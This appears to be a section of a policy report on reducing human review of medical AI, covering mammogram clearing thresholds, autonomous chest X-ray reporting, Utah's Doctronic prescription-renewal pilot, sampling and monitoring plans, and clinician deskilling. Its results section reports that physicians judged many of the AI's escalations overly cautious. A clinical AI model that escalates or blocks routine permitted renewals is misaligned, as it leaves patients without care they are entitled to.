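The simulation assumes that the first reader would work as carefully if an AI were the only other reader. The three-year follow-up for interval cancers is also not yet available. Some of the researchers worked for companies behind the AI, though the analysis took place in a secure workspace independent of the vendor.

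### Estimating how many cancers a threshold would delay

A hospital that wants AI to clear mammograms has to choose a threshold. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, offer a way to compare thresholds before any patient goes without a reader. Bernstein also led the experiments on how jurors judge radiologists. Like CoDoC, the framework compares the AI with what radiologists actually decided. The calculation has three steps:

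1. Count the cancers in the images that the AI would clear (G).
2. Subtract those that radiologists had also missed (B), because the AI doesn't make those patients worse off.
3. Subtract any extra cancers that radiologists would find in the remaining images because they have fewer to read and know that the AI has selected them. This is a share f of the cancers they had previously missed there (M).

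The net number of additional missed cancers is therefore:

G − B − fM

The researchers applied this to 114,229 mammograms from one US centre, using the open-source model Mirai. Of these, 864 were from women diagnosed with cancer within a year.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them (G) | 49 | 223 |
| Also missed by radiologists (B) | 19 | 82 |
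| Additional misses before the third step | 30 | 141 |
| Radiologists' misses in the remaining images (M) | 129 | 66 |
| Additional misses if f is 30% | 0 | 121 |
| Unneeded recalls avoided among cleared women | 2,444 | 5,803 |

Before the third step, the lower threshold saves about 1,370 readings for each cancer it delays, and the higher one saves about 600. At a minute per reading, that is 23 hours of a radiologist's time per delayed cancer at the lower threshold and 10 at the higher. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher saves only about 400 readings for each additional cancer delayed. A hospital considering clearing more images should look at this last figure, because the average of 600 understates the added risk.

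The claim that the lower threshold delays no cancers depends on f, the share of missed cancers that radiologists would find, and Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% only as an illustration. At the lower threshold, radiologists would have to find about 23% of the cancers they had missed to make up for the 30 that the AI cleared. At the higher threshold, even finding all 66 missed cancers would not make up for those the AI cleared.

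AITIC gives some reason to think radiologists can find many more cancers in the images they still read, but in that trial the AI helped them do so. Without that help, a higher share of cancers among the images might make radiologists more alert, or it might just lead them to recall more healthy women.

The figures come from one centre and exclude women without a year of follow-up there. Some radiologists also had tomosynthesis images that Mirai couldn't use. A hospital should therefore apply the method to its own records rather than copy either threshold.

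### Normal chest X-rays

Reporting a chest X-ray as normal is harder to automate safely than clearing a mammogram, because the AI has to rule out many diseases instead of one. Automation is attractive because it could reduce the backlog. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* estimates that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. It proposes that AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, though the doctor treating the patient could still ask one to look.

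The strongest British evidence comes from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which reports a year-long silent trial at five NHS hospital sites. In a silent trial, an AI analyses images in the background without affecting care. The AI classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses.

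The researchers give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 out of all 63,083 X-rays. But a radiologist would still read the 80% that the AI classed as abnormal. Among those it classed as normal, which might go unread, the miss rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often radiologists miss similar findings, and comparing the AI with radiologists' own reports can't measure this. Storey and colleagues suggest only that hospitals could give the X-rays classed as normal lower priority, so a radiologist would still read them later.

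A 2024 Danish study compared an AI's errors with those in radiologists' reports. According to RSNA, AI alone could have reported more than 20% of all the chest X-rays, with fewer clinically relevant errors than the existing reports. The researchers still wanted a prospective test before wide use.

Other studies report much larger reductions in workload. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which the share of X-rays that AI could sort alone ranged from 15% to 99.8%. In the study with the highest share, the AI missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective.

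The larger of those two studies, from Moscow, is the only large one done under real working conditions. The AI classed 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays from preventive check-ups as normal, but 290 of these were abnormal, about one in 1,100.

The review's counts for that result are hard to accept as they stand. They show no false alarms by the AI and imply that 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, although the review gives 1% to 20% as the usual range. The reviewers calculated the counts for most studies from published accuracy figures, so an unusual definition of "abnormal" may explain the discrepancy. The reviewers also belong to the team that carried out the Moscow study. Their conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical practice needs support from an independent trial that follows up the people whose X-rays the AI clears.

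### A checklist for workload claims

Four questions help to judge a claim that AI reduces the reading of screening images.

1. **Which readings did the researchers count?** A figure for first readings may leave out arbitration, extra reviews and images that the AI can't read. It also isn't a share of the department's time: Hovda and colleagues estimated that halving screening readings in Norway would free only about 4.5% of radiologists' working hours.

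2. **What happened to recalls?** The answer should include the change per 1,000 women and the number of recalls for each cancer found, since even a small rise can use up much of the time saved.

3. **Did anyone follow up the cleared cases?** Comparing the AI with radiologists' reports counts only the errors that radiologists didn't share. Finding the rest means waiting for interval cancers, which takes two years in a programme like Sweden's and three in the UK. A one-year follow-up will miss some of them.

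4. **Has another country repeated the result?** It should be the same result, with a similar arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found 17.6% more cancers with AI among 463,094 women in Germany, without more recalls. This supports MASAI's finding that AI helps radiologists detect cancer. But the German radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the programme kept double reading, so the study doesn't confirm that one reader is enough.

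Even a result repeated in several countries may not transfer to a new hospital. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone and found an average AUROC of 0.89, but they would expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. They concluded that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and for sorting images, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. Their search ended in December 2025, before AITIC and the final MASAI results appeared.

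The product may also have changed since the trial. MASAI and AITIC both used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers.

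A threshold can also stop working when the AI moves from old records to current patients. Researchers who ran Google's AI in the background at 12 NHS sites needed to reset the threshold because the AI's scores had shifted, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A hospital should therefore run the version it has bought in the background on its own patients before letting it remove any readings.

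## Reducing review in stages and monitoring the results

Running an AI in the background shows how often it agrees with clinicians, but not what happens to patients when nobody checks its decisions first. A health service can find that out by reducing review in stages: clinicians first approve every decision before it takes effect, then check every decision afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Utah's trial of prescription renewals with the company Doctronic, which began in January 2026, follows this plan. The state has published its contract with the company, its correspondence with critics and some early results.

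### What the AI may renew

Doctronic's AI can renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The list of about 190 drugs it can renew includes blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

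That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, even though the memo gives kidney tests as an example of information that matters for it. The list also includes ibuprofen and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the combination of ibuprofen with a blood thinner made the draft reply about a sore knee dangerous.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

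1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software looks the patient up in Surescripts, a record of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
3. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
4. It either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

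### The three phases

Accounts of the trial disagree about how quickly physician review is reduced. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, says that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% of prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the 10% sample starts in the second phase. The agreement between the state and the company supports neither account. They signed it in October 2025, though its heading still labels it a draft.

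| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The first phase covers 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. Those patients are spread over about 190 drugs, so the phase is a much weaker test than a separate count for each drug class would be. If one patient in 20 takes a blood thinner, physicians will have reviewed renewals for only 12 or 13 such patients before the AI starts renewing blood thinners by itself.

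The second phase produces as much information per case as the first, but it exposes patients to any errors until a physician reviews them. A doctor who finds a mistaken renewal the next day can phone the patient after a tablet or two, while one who checks a sample each month may not find it until the patient has taken 30. The agreement sets no deadline for reviews in phase two. Utah's newer trial with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams, is stricter. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a physician approves prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily for the next 500, and then reviews a sample each week.

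The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure the AI has to reach. The state says only that the AI must show "consistent safety" before the next phase. A pass mark fixed in advance would be better, because people who want the trial to continue can otherwise judge almost any result good enough.

### The first results

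In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed those. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The table converts the percentages into cases.

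| Per 1,000 requests | Cases |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Neither approved | 22 |
| **AI escalated to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is higher than the 91% but less reassuring, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals, they would presumably have questioned some. If each physician independently questioned 9% of renewals, both would approve only about 83%.

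The 22 renewals that neither physician approved weren't necessarily dangerous, since a missing blood test might have shown a normal result. But in phase three they would go to the pharmacy with at most a one in ten chance that anyone would review them afterwards.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. They may have been fair, but their employer needs high agreement to reach the next phase. They also judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If a patient on apixaban had developed a stomach ulcer and this was missing from that information, the physician reading the AI's summary would probably approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement.

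For the same reason, one of the state's more encouraging findings proves little about safety. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions are typical of a physician's given the same facts, but not that the facts were complete. The American College of Physicians similarly objected that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It wants evaluators to check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or does worse for underserved groups.

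Physicians judged 31% of escalations overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state, however, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Physicians agreed with the other 69% of escalations, and a less cautious system could easily approve some of those cases too. The results from May would also no longer describe the system in use.

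### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that nobody should renew a prescription without reassessing the patient.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the trial was "already operating safely at the standard of care." They invited the board, whose role is advisory, to review the data with them, and told its members that such letters should originate in public meetings.

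The reply addresses the board's demand for an immediate suspension better than it addresses the board's main worry. Physician review in phase one doesn't justify phases two and three, when renewals take effect before review. The value of that review also depends on how well physicians can spot the AI's errors, which the state hasn't reported testing.

The policy memo made the more substantial argument two weeks later, when it considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's full medical record. A Surescripts entry shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show declining kidney function, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a pregnancy. The memo points out, however, that conventional renewals often rely on equally little information. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and pharmacists in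 most states can dispense an emergency refill based on the dispensing history. Requiring a full record would also exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

This is a good reply to critics who compare the AI with an ideal appointment. But the memo concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that past records matter most in long-term illness. As a compromise, it recommends requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and to record the reason if they decline both.

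The memo also proposes tighter rules for particular drugs:

- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms.
- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, planned procedures and recently started painkillers such as ibuprofen. Any "yes" goes to a physician, who must also see the patient at about 90 days.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the patient should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.
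- Doctronic should drop terms of service that disclaim malpractice liability and cap damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater.

According to the slides, the state has since removed one drug, clarified the process for others, strengthened the requirements on records and updated the terms. The bleeding questions are a fixed rule of the kind that would have caught the ibuprofen error. They probably protect a patient on apixaban more than a physician's glance at the AI's summary does.

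### Where the trial stands

Seven months after launch, the trial was still in phase one, with a physician approving every renewal. The state had set up a joint working group with the board and begun an independent review of the data. That is an improvement on March, when *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* found no plans for independent evaluation. The agreement lasts 12 months from its signature in October 2025, and the state can extend it once, by up to a year.

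Evidence of benefit is weaker than evidence of safety. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk from disagreements between the AI and physicians. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit. But the office had no robust evidence that patients were better off, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It may therefore not know what patients gain when it has to decide whether to drop advance review.

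The possible gain is large. The memo cites an estimate linking 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. That 30% includes patients who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals won't help them.

Meanwhile, the state is expanding the programme. In October 2026 it announced three more trials: Nolla's, one for routine refills and one for pelvic floor exercise plans. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) reports that the state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test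 tools and report back. Utah has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

### What 250 cases can prove

Suppose phase one ends with 250 cases and no serious errors. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5%, the standard used in the rule of thumb for error-free checks, gives the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the result. For 250 cases, this rate is about 1.2%, or one serious error in 84 renewals.

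| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% |
| 250 (Doctronic's phase one) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ruling out a serious error rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 reviewed cases with no serious errors, or about 4,700 if reviewers find one. At 100,000 renewals a year, a 0.1% rate would mean 100 serious errors. Whether that is low enough depends on the drug and on how often doctors make the same mistakes, which Utah would have to measure separately.

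The real limit after phase one is higher than 1.2%. The AI recommends renewal in only 72% of cases, so 250 requests contain about 180 renewals that could have gone wrong. If reviewers find no serious errors in those 180, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7%. Reviewers also miss errors, and if they would notice only 60% of the serious ones, the rate could be almost 2.8%.

Repeat prescriptions for the same patient add less evidence about the AI's error rate than prescriptions for new patients, because errors in one patient's care can share a cause. If the AI has overlooked someone's kidney disease, for example, it may get all three of their renewals wrong, or none.

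The state need not wait for 3,000 cases before it changes anything. If Doctronic had handled 250 patients in seven months, 3,000 would take seven years at that pace. It makes more sense to reduce review at different speeds for different drugs. An unneeded renewal of vitamin D does almost no harm, so 250 clean cases may be enough for vitamins and antihistamines. Blood thinners could stay under advance review until physicians have reviewed a few thousand of their renewals.

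### What a sample can find

Phase three relies on sampling, which detects common errors well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions and 10 of them contain a serious error. A 10% sample would contain one of these on average, but there is a 35% chance that it contains none. With a 5% sample, which the agreement also allows, that chance is 60%. If reviewers recognise 60% of the errors they see, they will find no serious errors in even the 10% sample more than half the time.

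Choosing part of the sample by risk finds more errors for the same work. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for high-risk drugs and contain five of the ten errors. Reviewing 1,000 renewals at random finds one error on average, while reviewing all 500 high-risk renewals and a random 500 of the others finds just over five.

The random part of the sample is still necessary, because the risk-based part covers only cases where someone already expects errors. If the AI started to misread labels for a common statin, a team that checked only blood thinners would miss it. Random cases also allow an estimate of the overall error rate, as long as the analyst weights each group by its share of all renewals. In this example, dividing the errors found by the cases reviewed would make the AI's error rate look five times as high as it is.

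A small sample is also slow to show that the AI has got worse. Suppose physicians review a random 200 of 2,000 renewals each month. If the rate of serious errors rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the average number in the sample rises from 0.2 a month to one. An alarm triggered by a single error would go off in 18% of months even if the AI hadn't changed. Requiring two errors in a month would cut false alarms to about 2% of months, but the alarm would then take almost four months on average to go off. By then about 40 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal.

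### A monitoring plan

Reviewers' error counts therefore need support from measures that respond faster, such as the share of requests that the AI approves. With 2,000 requests a month and a usual approval rate of 72%, chance will rarely move the monthly figure by more than two percentage points. Someone should investigate a jump to 76%, although a harmless change in the mix of patients may explain it.

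The plan in the table combines several measures. The numbers are examples for a programme of about that size, and a larger programme could use tighter limits.

| What to watch | How | When to restore full review |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 200 random renewals a month, plus every renewal of the riskiest drugs | For one drug, after a serious error with that drug; for all drugs, after two in a month's random sample |
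| Patient outcomes | Hospital and pharmacy records, and calls to some patients | If bleeds, falls or admissions exceed those of similar patients who renew through a clinic |
| Drift | Monthly shares of requests approved and escalated | If either moves by more than 3 points and nobody can explain it within a week |
| Software changes | Notice from the vendor before each update | After any change to the model, its instructions or the drug list, until a new set of cases passes |
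| Reviewers | Planted errors and a count of overdue reviews | If reviewers miss too many, or fall two weeks behind |

The reviewers should not work for the company, and they should decide what they would do before they learn what the AI did. They also need information that the AI did not collect. A pharmacist could phone 50 patients a month and retake the history from the beginning. That would reveal the overlooked ulcer, which rereading the AI's summary cannot do. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every interaction. This costs little and covers every case, but the checker may miss the same things as the system it checks.

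The programme also needs to search actively for harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but the company may never hear about a patient who bleeds. That patient will go to an emergency department, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. The programme should also follow patients the AI escalated, because someone who gives up on the renewal and stops taking a blood pressure drug has been harmed too.

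Updates matter because a product tends to keep its approval even after it changes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law and health policy professor who now sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first faced. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs.

Utah can do much of this under its existing powers. It receives monthly reports, can prescribe further safeguards and can end the agreement at any time. It also expects companies to disclose publicly which phase a trial is in and when it changed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. But the agreement doesn't specify any event that would bring back full review. Without one, officials would have to decide under pressure, with a company arguing that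 two errors were bad luck. The company would sometimes be right, which is a reason to work out the rule's false-alarm rate beforehand and then keep to the rule.

### Whether full review can come back

A rule for restoring review is useful only if clinicians are available to do the reviewing and are still good at it. Deskilling threatens their ability to review well. The best-known evidence of it is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

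The researchers studied four centres in Poland that started using AI in late 2021 to highlight polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI arrived, the doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

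| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors. If loss of skill caused the fall, doctors who had done thousands of examinations got noticeably worse within three months, even though they used AI only part of the time.

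That is quick enough to make some critics doubt the explanation. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and that tired doctors find fewer adenomas. Another reason for doubt, shown in the last row of the table, is that doctors using the AI also found adenomas less often than before it arrived, although trials have generally found that such tools raise detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the AI may have made up for only part of a real loss of skill. The study can't separate these explanations.

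Renewing a prescription is a different kind of task from spotting a polyp on a moving image, and nobody has shown that doctors lose the ability to do it. But physicians who go a year without taking a medication history themselves could plausibly lose that ability. A hospital can guard against this by having its reviewers handle some cases each month without the AI and comparing their results over time. It could also use these cases to compare the reviewers' error rate with the AI's.

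The more immediate danger is losing the reviewers altogether. Reviewing 10,000 renewals a month at two minutes each takes 333 hours, about two physicians' full-time work. A company that has moved to a 10% sample will have no reason to keep two physicians free in case something goes wrong. Before it reduces review, it should have either a contract for extra reviewers at short notice or a plan for switching the AI off.

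Switching the AI off is easier to plan for in Utah because pharmacists there can already dispense, without a prescriber's approval, an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug that a patient is taking. The refill can be for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Most patients could therefore keep taking their tablets for a few weeks while they arranged to see a clinician.
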